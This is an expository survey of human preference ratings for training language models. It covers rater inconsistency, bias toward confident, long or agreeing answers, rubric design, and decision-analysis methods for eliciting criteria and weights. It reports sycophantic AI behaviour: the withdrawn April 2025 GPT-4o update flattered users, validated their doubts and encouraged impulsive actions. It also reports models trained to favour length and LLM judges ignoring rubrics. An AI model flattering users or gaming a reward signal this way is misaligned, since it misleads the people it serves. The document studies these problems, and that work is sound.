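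According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), many rating projects give raters only vague criteria to follow, especially when the raters are experts, and expect the reward model to learn what matters from the ratings. But even experts sometimes use shortcuts to judge citations. Because a reward model only has to predict ratings, it will learn the shortcuts along with the expertise.

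### Ratings with no preference behind them

Training on ratings also assumes that raters have preferences to report. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that they often don't, particularly on questions of value. They cite survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which many people who were asked the same political questions at different times gave close to random answers. They sort ratings into four types, illustrated here with scores out of 100 that the same person gave to the same reply on different occasions, taken from PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of conversations with language models.

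| Type of response | What the rater is doing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Giving a score without having an opinion | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | Forming an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | Misunderstanding the task or not paying attention | A reply that only repeated the question: 47 and 1 |
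| Genuine preference | Expressing a real view, though perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests to tell these apart: asking for the same rating twice, rewording the item without changing its meaning, reversing the order of two answers, and checking whether a person takes a similar position on different items that involve the same value. They suggest discarding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, and treating constructed preferences with caution. Someone who prefers A to B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and training on that preference can be reasonable.

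Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of very similar items in PRISM that the same person had rated. The two scores were at least 15 points apart in 136 pairs, or 20%. Of these, 44 were exact repeats, with the same prompt, reply and model. They classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference.

So 57% of the exact repeats were non-attitudes, but that figure can't be applied to ratings in general, because the researchers selected these cases for inconsistency. The classification also depends on what the researchers think a person could reasonably have an opinion about. They assume nobody has a real preference about greetings, but a rater who had just seen a wittier greeting might have had a reason to rate the next one lower.

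Some of the PRISM figures are also hard to reconcile. The reported average gap across all 683 pairs is 23.7 points, yet 80% of the pairs differed by less than 15. Even if all of those pairs differed by close to 15 points, the other 20% would have to differ by nearly 60 on average, but the exact repeats differed by only 35.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, has a cleaner test, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, including three pairs with the same meaning but different wording. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. The reworded version mentioned maximising the reactor's power output, so someone who knows little about reactors could have taken it for an ordinary engineering question. That rater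 may have had a firm view of what counts as harmful but not recognised the harm in the reworded request.

Two prompts with the same meaning should get the same score under any sensible guideline, so a rater who scores them very differently has misapplied the guideline at least once. Repeated and reworded items are therefore a useful check on adherence, even when the guidelines are vague.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

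When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They write in the abstract that this filtering also moved average ratings by over 13 points out of 100. But in their analysis, 13.19 points is the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent half of the raters, who saw more harm, and the less consistent half. If the halves are the same size, removing the less consistent one would raise the average by only about 6.6 points.

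Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency isn't random noise that averages out, because inconsistent raters also tend to judge more permissively. They may be right, but the rating scale could produce the same pattern. A rater who scores nearly every prompt between 90 and 100 can't be inconsistent by 15 points, whereas one who uses the whole scale can be, and will also have a lower average. If so, removing "inconsistent" raters would mostly remove people who distinguish between degrees of harm and keep those who rate everything as harmful.

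Nobody knows which of the changed verdicts were improvements, because there were no correct answers to compare them with. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering produces better reward models. They also found that raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained little or none of their inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid the problem by recruiting different kinds of people. Repeating some items would at least show how inconsistent the raters are.

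### Consistent raters with different meanings of "helpful"

A rater can pass every consistency test and still use a criterion that the guidelines weren't meant to set. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) gives the example of someone who has just lost a job, is frightened, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. One reply says to file for unemployment benefits today, work out monthly spending and check health insurance options. Another says to take time to process the loss and reach out to friends and family.

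If the guidelines say to choose the more helpful of two replies, one practical and one emotionally supportive, raters will choose differently depending on which of those qualities they take "helpful" to mean. Each rater may still make the same choice every time, however the question is worded, and can truthfully say that they followed the guidelines.

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that disagreement over what a word means needs a different remedy from disagreement about values. If two raters understand a word in the guidelines the same way but want different things from a model, developers might train it to treat different users differently. If the raters are only reading the word differently, developers should rewrite the guidelines. Interviewing raters about how they understand each criterion would help to show which kind of disagreement it is, but giving them the same items again would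 not.

Ariel and Laban ran into criteria drift themselves when they were testing their scoring rules. A model had given a person with diabetes a training plan that ignored the diabetes. The researcher with a clinical background scored it 0 out of 3 for advancing the person's goal, because following the plan could cause harm. The other, a behavioural scientist, gave it 2 because it contained steps the person could act on. They added a rule that advice which ignores such a constraint can score at most 1, and their scores became 0 and 1. They settled this rule before the main scoring began, so it applied equally to all the models they were comparing.

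### Confidence, length and agreement

Raters who understand a criterion may still respond to something else. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write answers in more and less assertive tones. Raters noticed fewer factual errors when the tone was assertive. This is better evidence that raters depart from their criteria than a general preference for confident answers would be, because these raters were looking for factual errors, and a confident tone doesn't make a statement true. They may have used confidence as a substitute for accuracy, as people do with fluent writing, whether or not they liked the tone.

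In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues analysed existing comparisons between answers and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's stated views. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites this result and adds that raters who work under the same conditions may all develop the same bias, which the usual checks of agreement between raters would miss.

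Later evidence on whether raters prefer answers that agree with the user is mixed. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that raters systematically reward sycophantic answers. But *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested this in three datasets and found no general preference for agreement. Ties were the most common result in all three. In one, Community Alignment, which yielded 32,891 comparisons by people in five countries, answers that agreed with the user had almost no overall advantage. Raters preferred agreement only with certain combinations of claims, users and instructions to raters.

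Raters who like agreement and raters who dislike it may have cancelled out in that overall figure. If the instructions make a difference, better guidelines might reduce sycophancy at its source. But the three datasets also differ in other ways, so they can't show how much the instructions contributed.

Raters also tend to prefer longer answers. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the answers that people chose were only slightly longer than those they rejected, and length, sentiment and politeness each had little influence alone. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research in which training greatly amplified a slight preference for length. The two findings are compatible because, as in the earlier example of flattery, training can turn a preference too weak to notice in any one rater into a strong tendency in the model.

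Raters who choose a longer answer may still be following the guidelines, because it may contain more of what the user asked for. *Reward Bias Substitution* also describes a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues in which two methods for reducing reward models' sensitivity to length made them worse at predicting people's choices overall. The failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people favoured the longer answer. To show that raters favour length itself, researchers would have to pad answers without adding anything useful.

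There is less evidence about formatting. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where visitors compare answers from different language models. It warns that some visitors may vote without reading both answers carefully, or go by length, tone or formatting, but it does not measure this. The visitors' prompts were also open-ended, which makes it hard to separate a bias towards style from a real preference, such as choosing bullet points because they are easier to scan.

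The scoring manual that Ariel and Laban wrote for their raters lists mistakes that came up during trial scoring, including treating a long answer as a substantial one, giving too much weight to a sympathetic opening paragraph, and marking down correct answers for being blunt. These mistakes suggest that an answer's length and tone can still sway raters when the criteria are explicit.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

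In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. A user who clicks thumbs-up is not applying guidelines, and may only mean that she enjoyed the answer.

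The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small-scale test seemed to like it, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers, who try out new models by talking to them, were uneasy about the change in tone and said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the measurements over these impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would be willing to block a release because of such impressions, even when the measurements look good.

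The favourable user data recorded what people liked, so the disagreement was largely between two sets of feelings, not between feelings and measurements. A user who receives one flattering answer may just be pleased, but a tester who has spent a long time with earlier versions can notice that the flattery is new. That time gives testers some of the experience that Kahneman and Klein think an intuition needs before it deserves trust.

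Acting on the testers' vague unease would also have kept OpenAI closer to its stated criteria than relying on the test results did. Its published rules for model behavior already included one against sycophancy, but no release test covered that rule. A reviewer's feeling can be useful when it draws attention to a stated criterion that nobody has checked.

This is a single case, and people remember it because the testers turned out to be right. To judge how much weight to give the testers' unease, OpenAI would also need to count the harmless updates that made them uneasy. Suppose that 5 updates in 100 have a serious flaw, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the flawed ones and 20% of the others. They would then be uneasy about 23 updates, of which only 4 are flawed. Their unease wouldn't justify cancelling all 23, but it would justify asking them what bothered them and designing a test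 for it.

### Better rubrics and worse ones

Giving raters a rubric is a more direct way to keep them to the criteria. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers that are hard to judge, often because the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. For each pair, experts wrote two to ten yes-or-no questions that a good answer should satisfy. They saw only the user's instruction, not the answers, so they couldn't tailor the questions to the answer they preferred.

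Two people experienced in evaluating language models then judged 100 of the pairs, using either the experts' rubrics or rubrics written by Gemini, Google's language model. Gemini also judged the pairs. The table shows how often each chose the answer that people had preferred in the original data. Guessing would score 50%.

| | Expert-written rubric | Gemini-written rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 92% | 61% |
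| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

One of the benchmark's examples suggests why the rubrics differ so much. A user asks for code that converts any database query from one language to another and handles every possible case, which isn't realistic. The experts' rubric requires the answer to acknowledge this and to say which cases it covers. The model-written rubric treats the request as achievable and requires particular software libraries. It therefore favours an answer that falsely claims to handle every case over one that states its limits.

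The human judges may have scored 61% because they faithfully followed bad criteria, rather than because they neglected the rubric. The same two people were right far more often with better criteria.

Nobody judged the pairs without a rubric, so we can't tell from the study how much even the experts' rubrics helped people, or whether the Gemini rubrics were worse than having none. Zhang and colleagues did test language models without a rubric. DeepSeek-v3.2, for example, chose correctly 38.8% of the time with no rubric, 57.8% with its own and 84.9% with the experts'. Its low score without a rubric reflects how misleading the pairs are, but people may not be misled by the same things.

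Language models acting as judges don't always follow a rubric, even a good one. In one case, a model wrote that an answer failed the requirement to provide complete, reusable code, but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. In another, both answers met every requirement, so the model invented a further criterion to break the tie. People may well do the same, but they seldom write down their reasoning in enough detail to show it.

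### Lay raters with a detailed rubric

Ariel and Laban tested whether people who had not helped to write a rubric could apply it. Their benchmark measures how often language models offer comfort in place of the practical help that someone asked for. They recruited two members of the public through the website Prolific and asked each of them to score 191 replies from 0 to 3 on three scales:

- how far the reply advances the person's stated goal;
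- whether it deals with facts that make the goal unrealistic, such as an age limit for airline pilots (scored only where there are such facts);
- how far emotional support has taken the place of useful content.

For the last scale, raters imagined deleting every purely supportive sentence and judged whether what remained was still a proper answer. This gave them a specific task, so they didn't have to rely on a general impression. Before starting, they also read the criteria for each score, studied four worked examples and took a comprehension check.

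The usual measure of agreement on such scales is weighted kappa. It is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely, and large disagreements lower it more than small ones.

| Scale | Agreement between the two raters | Agreement between their average and the researchers' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Advances the goal | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Deals with unrealistic goals | 0.89 | 0.90 |
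| Support replaces content | 0.79 | 0.82 |

These figures are high for subjective judgements, and the raters' agreement with the researchers is the more relevant evidence that they followed the guidelines. But there were only two raters, and about half the replies in the sample had the problem, which makes agreement easier. On the third scale, the researchers' own agreement was 0.82 for these replies and 0.76 for the full set of 4,134.

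It is also unclear how much the rubric contributed, since no group worked without it. The raters were asked one question that didn't refer to the rubric, which was whether the chatbot had put being nice ahead of being useful. They gave the same answer for 172 of the 191 replies, an ordinary kappa of about 0.75. Perhaps they would have spotted most of the problem replies without the rubric. But they answered this question in the same survey, after learning what to look for, so their answers don't show how raters who never saw the rubric would have done.

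The raters also said how helpful they found each reply, and these impressions had a correlation of only 0.42 with the researchers' scores for advancing the goal. When the raters used the rubric to score how well each reply advanced the goal, each rater's weighted kappa with the researchers was about 0.87. The two statistics aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large. It suggests that the raters could keep to the stated criterion even when their own impression of a reply was different.

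Legal work may be harder to score this way. In *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared pairs of answers to legal questions, using rubrics written by people with legal training. In a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs, the annotators agreed about 80% of the time overall, but only 65% of the time on tasks that involved analysing facts and evidence. The check was too small for that difference to mean much, and the study again had no comparison without a rubric.

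Rubrics can also reintroduce a bias they were meant to remove. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which models trained on rubric scores, like those trained on raters' preferences, began to write longer answers. Questions about whether something was present in the answer carried 90.2% of the weight in those rubrics. Longer answers satisfied more of these questions, but not more of the questions about whether something was absent. A rater who applied such a rubric perfectly would still tend to favour longer answers, unless the rubric also took off points for padding.

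## How goals and weights are elicited before a review

Keeping to a rubric helps only if its criteria and weights are good. Decision analysts call the work of drawing these out of people *elicitation*. In a thorough elicitation, a reviewer lists her goals, separates ends from means, defines a scale for each criterion, sets weights, states any limits that strengths elsewhere can't offset, and decides how to handle exceptions. The hospital recruiter skipped most of this when she wrote down her three criteria.

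### Listing the goals

In *Value-Focused Thinking*, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney argues that people usually make decisions backwards. They find an option, then work out what they want by considering its pros and cons. In value-focused thinking, they first work out what they care about, then use that to look for options and information. Reviewers of AI recommendations can easily work backwards, because the tool gives them an option before they have thought about their goals.

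Listing goals is harder than it sounds. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to write down every objective that mattered to them in a decision they had recently made or were about to make. The students then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of about 30, and marked which of these they had already written down.

| Decision | Students | Relevant objectives they had listed | Relevant objectives they had missed |
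|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time business degree | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Executive business degree | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

On average, students missed more than half of the objectives they later called relevant. The internship group did no better, although they were choosing an internship at the time and had a week to think about it. Students also missed objectives they considered important. The executive students ranked their objectives a week later, and 35% of them had not listed the one they ranked first. The internship students rated the objectives they had missed 6.8 out of 9 for importance, compared with 7.4 for those they had listed.

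People may tick an objective on a list because it looks sensible, without caring much about it. To check for this, the researchers added mentoring other employees, an objective nobody had mentioned, to the internship students' final ratings. It scored only 2.9, so the students weren't endorsing everything. But the number of missed objectives also depends on how finely the researchers divided the list. The list had separate entries for a full-time offer from the same firm, better chances of offers elsewhere, and help in choosing a job after graduation, which some students might consider one goal.

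Bond and colleagues also describe Keeney's work with 12 executives at Seagate Software, which Seagate had formed from about a dozen companies it had bought. He interviewed each executive for about an hour about the new company's objectives and let them amend their lists afterwards. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, of which the average executive had mentioned 14, or 36%. The executives agreed that the combined list represented the company's objectives. Their agreement is weaker evidence than the students' ticks, because a group can approve a list without each member caring about everything on it.

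Bond and colleagues did not test whether incomplete lists lead to worse decisions. A missing criterion may make little difference if applicants who do well on it also do well on the listed ones. It matters most when it would favour a different applicant, and a reviewer can't know how often that happens until she has thought of the criterion.

A later experiment suggests that warning people about missed objectives helps them list more. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, had 295 business students list their objectives for an internship, then asked them to add any they had missed. Students who were only asked to check for omissions added 0.55 objectives on average. Those who first read that people usually miss more than half of their objectives, and that the missing ones are just as important, added 2.77, or 4.87 if they were also asked for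 at least nine more. Students rated the additions as highly as their original objectives, but those who read the message had just been told to expect this.

Giving people examples did not help. In another of the experiments, students who saw four sample objectives before starting missed 10.8 relevant objectives, compared with 7.9 for students without help. The samples probably kept their attention on similar ideas. For the same reason, Keeney advises members of a group to write separate lists before they talk. The hospital's recruiter, the payroll manager and a nurse who has been paid wrongly would probably produce a better list this way than in a meeting.

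### Separating ends from means

Keeney distinguishes *fundamental objectives*, which matter for their own sake, from *means objectives*, which matter only because they help achieve other objectives. For an oil pipeline, following safety procedures is a means to sound construction, which reduces accidents and therefore deaths. He advises people to leave means objectives out when they compare options, because someone who scores a pipeline on both safety procedures and expected deaths counts the same benefit twice.

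A reviewer can tell the two apart by repeatedly asking why she cares about each item. The recruiter cares about payroll experience because experienced people make fewer mistakes, and she cares about mistakes because the hospital's staff need their wages in full and on time. The same reasoning applies to the restaurant's books, where she can ask whether keeping them taught B to pay people correctly. Before B applied, she could have decided whether bookkeeping in general teaches this.

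Keeney's advice is harder to apply to hiring, however, because the recruiter can't observe how accurately an applicant will run the payroll and has to rely on evidence such as experience and a work sample. If both are evidence of accuracy, their relative weight depends on how well each predicts it, which she may be able to judge better from the hospital's records than from her own opinion. She can't use the records to decide how much accuracy matters compared with, say, patience with a worried colleague, because that is a question of values.

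### Defining the scales

The reviewer also needs a scale for each criterion that defines what earns a high or low score. Keeney and Gregory say in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (2005) that a good measure is unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. "Payroll experience, out of ten" is ambiguous, since one careful person could give a restaurant bookkeeper 2 and another could give the same bookkeeper 6. A better scale might give 0 for no experience, 4 for keeping a small firm's books, 7 for two years of running a payroll for at least 50 people, and 10 for five years of running one in a hospital.

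The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, describes two ways to set the ends of a scoring scale. A *local scale* runs from the worst to the best of the available options, while a *global scale* has ends that don't depend on the options. A recruiter who wants to set her criteria before she sees any applicants needs a global scale, because she doesn't yet know who will be best or worst.

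### Weighting the swings

People find it easier to weigh specific amounts than general ideas. Keeney suggests asking whether it is worth $30 million to cut an oil platform's yearly risk of failure from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, rather than whether safety is more important than cost, which has no useful answer. Over 20 years, the lower risk would prevent 0.02 failures on average, so someone who would spend the $30 million values preventing a failure at $1.5 billion or more.

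*Swing weighting* applies this idea to a set of criteria. Take the vacancy with three criteria: a work sample, experience and an interview, each scored from 0 to 10. The recruiter imagines an applicant who scores 0 on all three and asks which score she would most like to raise to 10. She chooses the work sample and gives that improvement, or swing, a value of 100. She then compares the other swings with it. Raising experience from 0 to 10 seems half as valuable, so it gets 50, and raising the interview score gets 17. Each weight is the value of one swing divided by the sum of all of them:

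wᵢ = sᵢ / Σs

- Work sample: 100 / 167 = 0.60
- Experience: 50 / 167 = 0.30
- Interview: 17 / 167 = 0.10

She can check whether she agrees with what the numbers imply. The swings in experience and interview add up to 67, so she should prefer someone with a perfect work sample and nothing else to someone with a useless work sample and top marks for the other two. If that seems wrong, she needs to change a number, or she may not want an additive model at all. Adding up scores makes sense only if the value of doing well on one criterion doesn't depend on the others. For example, no set of weights can express a recruiter's rule that a good interview matters "only if the work sample is decent."

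The British government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, last updated in 2024, warns against setting weights by importance alone. In its example of buying a family car, safety is very important but should have little weight if all the cars are about equally safe.

With local scales, the recruiter must therefore set the weights again whenever the range of applicants changes. For example, the first group of applicants might have scores from 0 to 10 on every criterion. In the next group, the work samples all score between 6 and 8, while the other ranges stay the same. On a local scale, 6 becomes 0 and 8 becomes 100. The swing for work samples is now two points instead of ten, so if every point is equally valuable, it is worth 20 instead of 100. The other two swings are still 50 and 17, so the new weights are 0.23, 0.57 and 0.20.

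| | Work sample | Experience | Interview | Total with old weights | Total with new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant C | 8, rescaled to 100 | 4, rescaled to 40 | 5, rescaled to 50 | 77 | 56 |
| Applicant D | 6, rescaled to 0 | 9, rescaled to 90 | 5, rescaled to 50 | 32 | 61 |

With the old weights, C wins easily because a two-point lead on the work sample counts as much as a ten-point lead did before. The new weights put D ahead, and the old weights do too when applied to the original scores (6.8 for D and 6.5 for C). The recruiter's values never changed, and with a global scale from 0 to 10 she could have kept her weights too. This is another reason to use a global scale for criteria fixed in advance.

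### Comparing criteria in pairs

In the *analytic hierarchy process* (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, people compare criteria two at a time. They say how many times more important one is than the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). The recruiter says that the work sample is 2 times as important as experience and 6 times as important as the interview, and that experience is 3 times as important as the interview. Each reverse comparison is the reciprocal:

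| | Work sample | Experience | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work sample | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Experience | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| Interview | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 |

If A is this table of numbers and w is the list of weights, the weights are the solution of

Aw = λmax w

where λmax is the largest number for which a solution exists (the table's largest eigenvalue). Here the weights are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, as in swing weighting. In the first row, for example, 1 × 0.60 + 2 × 0.30 + 6 × 0.10 = 1.80, which is 3 times the first weight. The other rows also give 3 times their own weights, so λmax is 3. It equals the number of criteria, n, only when the comparisons are perfectly consistent, and these are, because 2 × 3 = 6.

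Now suppose that she answers 1/3 to the last question, which makes the interview 3 times as important as experience. This contradicts her first two answers. For three criteria,

λmax = 1 + t + 1/t, where t = ∛(a₁₂ × a₂₃ / a₁₃)

Here a₁₂ compares the first criterion with the second, and so on. Her answers make t the cube root of 2 × 1/3 ÷ 6, or about 0.48, and λmax about 3.56. Two more formulas turn this into a measure of inconsistency:

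- consistency index: CI = (λmax − n) / (n − 1) = 0.56 / 2 = 0.28
- consistency ratio: CR = CI / RI = 0.28 / 0.58 = 0.48

RI is the average consistency index of tables filled in at random, about 0.58 for three criteria. Her answers are nearly half as inconsistent as random ones, which puts the ratio well above the usual limit of 0.1. The equation still produces neat-looking weights of 0.63, 0.15 and 0.22, so without the ratio she might not notice anything wrong. She may only have entered the last comparison backwards.

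A low consistency ratio doesn't show that the weights are right, since someone can be consistently mistaken about what she wants. A high ratio can result from the limits of the scale as well as from inconsistent answers. If she thinks the work sample is 3 times as important as experience, and experience is 5 times as important as the interview, she should rate the work sample 15 times as important as the interview, but the scale stops at 9.

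The best-known criticism of AHP is *rank reversal*. In its original form, people also use AHP to score the options, and each option's score on a criterion is its share of the total for all options. Adding an option changes everyone's share. Valerie Belton and Tony Gear showed in 1983 that adding a copy of the leading option could make it fall behind another. Here is an example with the recruiter's weights:

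| | Work sample | Experience | Interview | Total with two applicants | Total after a copy of E applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant E | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Applicant F | 3 | 8 | 9 | 0.48 | 0.37 |

E ranks above F until another candidate with the same scores as E applies, and then F ranks first. E's lead over F on the work sample falls from 0.50 to 0.29 because E and the new candidate now share most of the points for that criterion. F's leads on the other two criteria shrink much less.

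Saaty and other defenders replied that new options sometimes should change a ranking. For example, a person may like a hat less after seeing it on everyone else. That is reasonable for hats, but the hospital learns nothing about whether E would run the payroll better than F when a third applicant arrives. The defenders also offered versions of the method in which people divide each score by the best one instead of the total, or rate every option against fixed standards. Dividing by the best score stops copies from changing the order, though a new option that beats the previous best score can still change it. Fixed standards prevent both problems.

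Rank reversal is a problem with scoring options, so the hospital could still use AHP to set its weights and then score applicants on global scales. A more serious weakness for the weights is that the question "How much more important is the work sample?" doesn't specify the range of scores on each criterion. The recruiter can fix this by comparing changes in score, or swings, for example by asking how much better it is to raise the work sample from 0 to 10 than to raise experience from 0 to 10.

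### Limits and exceptions

In an additive model, strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another, even when it shouldn't. For example, a good interview shouldn't make up for an applicant's inability to calculate overtime if the job requires it. The Government Analysis Function suggests setting absolute minimums and removing options that fall below them before comparing the rest, but warns against narrowing the range unnecessarily. A minimum of 4 removes an option that scores 3.9 and keeps one that scores 4.0, though the difference may come from one marker's mood.

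Stating these limits beforehand also makes it easier to judge whether reviewers kept to their criteria. If the recruiter who privately ruled out anyone scoring below 4 at interview had declared that rule, choosing B would have followed her stated criteria. Without the declaration, an auditor could reasonably suspect that she made up the rule to justify her choice.

Reviewers also need a rule for handling exceptions to their criteria. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) draws on work by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit on *second-order decisions*, which are decisions about how to decide. People often make these before a case arises, to save effort later. They can adopt a strict rule, or a presumption that holds unless there is a good enough reason to set it aside.

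A presumption suits the recruiter better than a strict rule, because she can't foresee everything that will turn up in a file. Applicants with the highest totals would get interviews unless she can name a fact that no criterion covers, explain which fundamental objective it affects, and agree to count it for any other applicant. She could cite experience with the software the hospital is about to install, but not "there was something about B". This will exclude some sound intuitions that she can't put into words, but the loss is probably small because recruiters rarely get the feedback that makes intuition reliable. The same requirement could be harmful on a ward where experienced nurses notice infections before tests detect them.

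### What pre-commitment fixes and leaves open

The reviewer could commit to the results by sending a colleague a dated copy of the weights, scales, limits and exception rule before she opens any files. Some of the experiments on committing to a standard first suggest that this can reduce bias. It also makes later changes visible, even if it doesn't prevent them. If the recruiter moves eight percentage points from experience to writing after reading B's file, the colleague still has the original weights.

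Seeing the case before setting weights causes different problems from seeing the recommendation first. If a recruiter sets her weights after reading the files but before seeing the tool's labels, candidate B's letter can still influence them, though the labels can't. She may also know roughly which qualities the tool scores highly. If she ranks long service first because she expects the tool to score it highly, her criteria will seldom conflict with its recommendations, but she has hardly made an independent judgement.

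Pre-commitment can't settle what a vague word means. After a recruiter has signed and dated a list that includes "clear writing", she can still count B's funny letter as clear and A's plain one as dull. Pre-commitment also doesn't supply missing criteria. If reviewers are like the students Bond and colleagues studied, a recruiter's first list will contain about half of what she cares about, and the more strictly she keeps to it, the less the other half can influence her.

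Stating criteria in advance doesn't make biased criteria fair. Someone who wants to hire a man can do so without knowing which applicants are men, by giving a high weight to qualifications that men usually have and then applying the criteria exactly as stated. A hospital hiring someone to run its payroll can check for this by testing the criteria on last year's applicants before adopting them. If a rule about employment gaps would have removed 30% of the women and 10% of the men, someone needs to show that the rule helps identify people who can run a payroll.

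### Whether elicitation creates preferences

Eliciting goals and weights before a review assumes that reviewers already have them. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often work out their preferences when asked, and that how they are asked affects the answer. In a classic demonstration, people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a poor chance of a large prize, then put a higher price on the bet they turned down. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) draws on this research to argue that eliciting a preference also influences how it forms.

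If they are right, the recruiter's weight of 0.60 for the work sample may partly be a product of swing weighting. If she had divided 100 points among the criteria instead, she might have given it 0.45, probably just as sincerely.

The usual check is to ask for the weights in several ways and look into any disagreements. After weighting the swing from worst to best on each criterion, a recruiter could compare the criteria in pairs, then choose between invented applicants. If she prefers an applicant with a lower weighted total, she has to decide whether the weights or her choice was mistaken. Agreement between the methods supports the weights, but she may just be remembering her earlier answers, so it helps to leave a week between methods.

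If the methods still disagree, she can check whether the difference changes the result. The options appraisal guidance gives an example in which option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5. Giving ten percentage points more weight to the second criterion puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. If people can't agree on those ten points, the method doesn't settle which option is better. The guidance also appears to contain an error, because C's score on the first criterion is 40 in one table and 80 in the later ones. With a score of 40, A would win under both sets of weights.

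Slovic's objection is most damaging to elicitation as a way of discovering what a reviewer already thinks. Hospitals mostly need a policy they can defend to applicants, and that policy doesn't have to exist before elicitation. The recruiter will construct her preferences at some point, and if she does so before reading the files, she at least can't tailor them to B.

Benk and Sokol raise a related difficulty with what they call large-world problems, where people only partly know their goals and the possible outcomes, and develop preferences as they decide. Fixing the criteria early may leave out the hardest part of such a decision. Hiring a payroll administrator is probably not a large-world problem, since hospitals do it repeatedly and know roughly what goes wrong. Choosing the first person to run a new department may well be one, and there a reviewer might do better to plan a date for revising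 the criteria than to treat them as final.

### Elicitation with language models

Language models can now carry out most of these steps. In *CritLens* (2026), a person states a goal, such as choosing printers for a remote team. A model then proposes four to six main criteria, divides each into two to four narrower ones, and compares them in pairs on Saaty's scale. The software calculates the weights and checks that the consistency ratio is below 0.1, and a person reviews the result. *CritLens* includes this review partly because earlier work found that models' comparisons can depend on the order of the items and favour longer text.

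When a model drafts the criteria, the reviewer gets an AI recommendation about her criteria before she gets one about the case. If sample objectives narrow people's thinking, a complete and well-organised draft may narrow it further. As a precaution, the reviewer could write her own list first, try to double its length, and only then ask the model what she has missed. The model's draft would then work like the master list that helped the students in Bond and colleagues' research recognise objectives they had forgotten. She would still need to be selective, because criteria written by language models can be poor, as the comparison of expert-written and Gemini-written rubrics showed.

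*Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automatic version with several AI agents, in which a "captain" agent is instructed to identify the problem, choose three to five criteria, weight them, score the alternatives and rank them. In another version, a separate agent sets the weights, but its instructions include the alternatives as well as the criteria. This breaks the main rule of pre-commitment, though withholding the alternatives until the weights are final would easily fix it. Even then, the stated criteria would be the model's, so a reviewer who accepted them unread could follow them perfectly without having had any part in setting them.

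*From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a method that infers people's preferences from their judgements. Participants judged a series of items, and the researchers fitted a preference model to their answers. The system then described what seemed to be each person's three strongest preferences. In one version, people confirmed or removed each description. In another, they could also change the strength of each preference on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". A hospital could use this method on old files before a new vacancy opens. It might suit reviewers who can recognise their policy but can't put numbers on it, like the accounting students who picked out their own fitted weights. But past judgements contain biases, and a reviewer may approve a flattering description of them.

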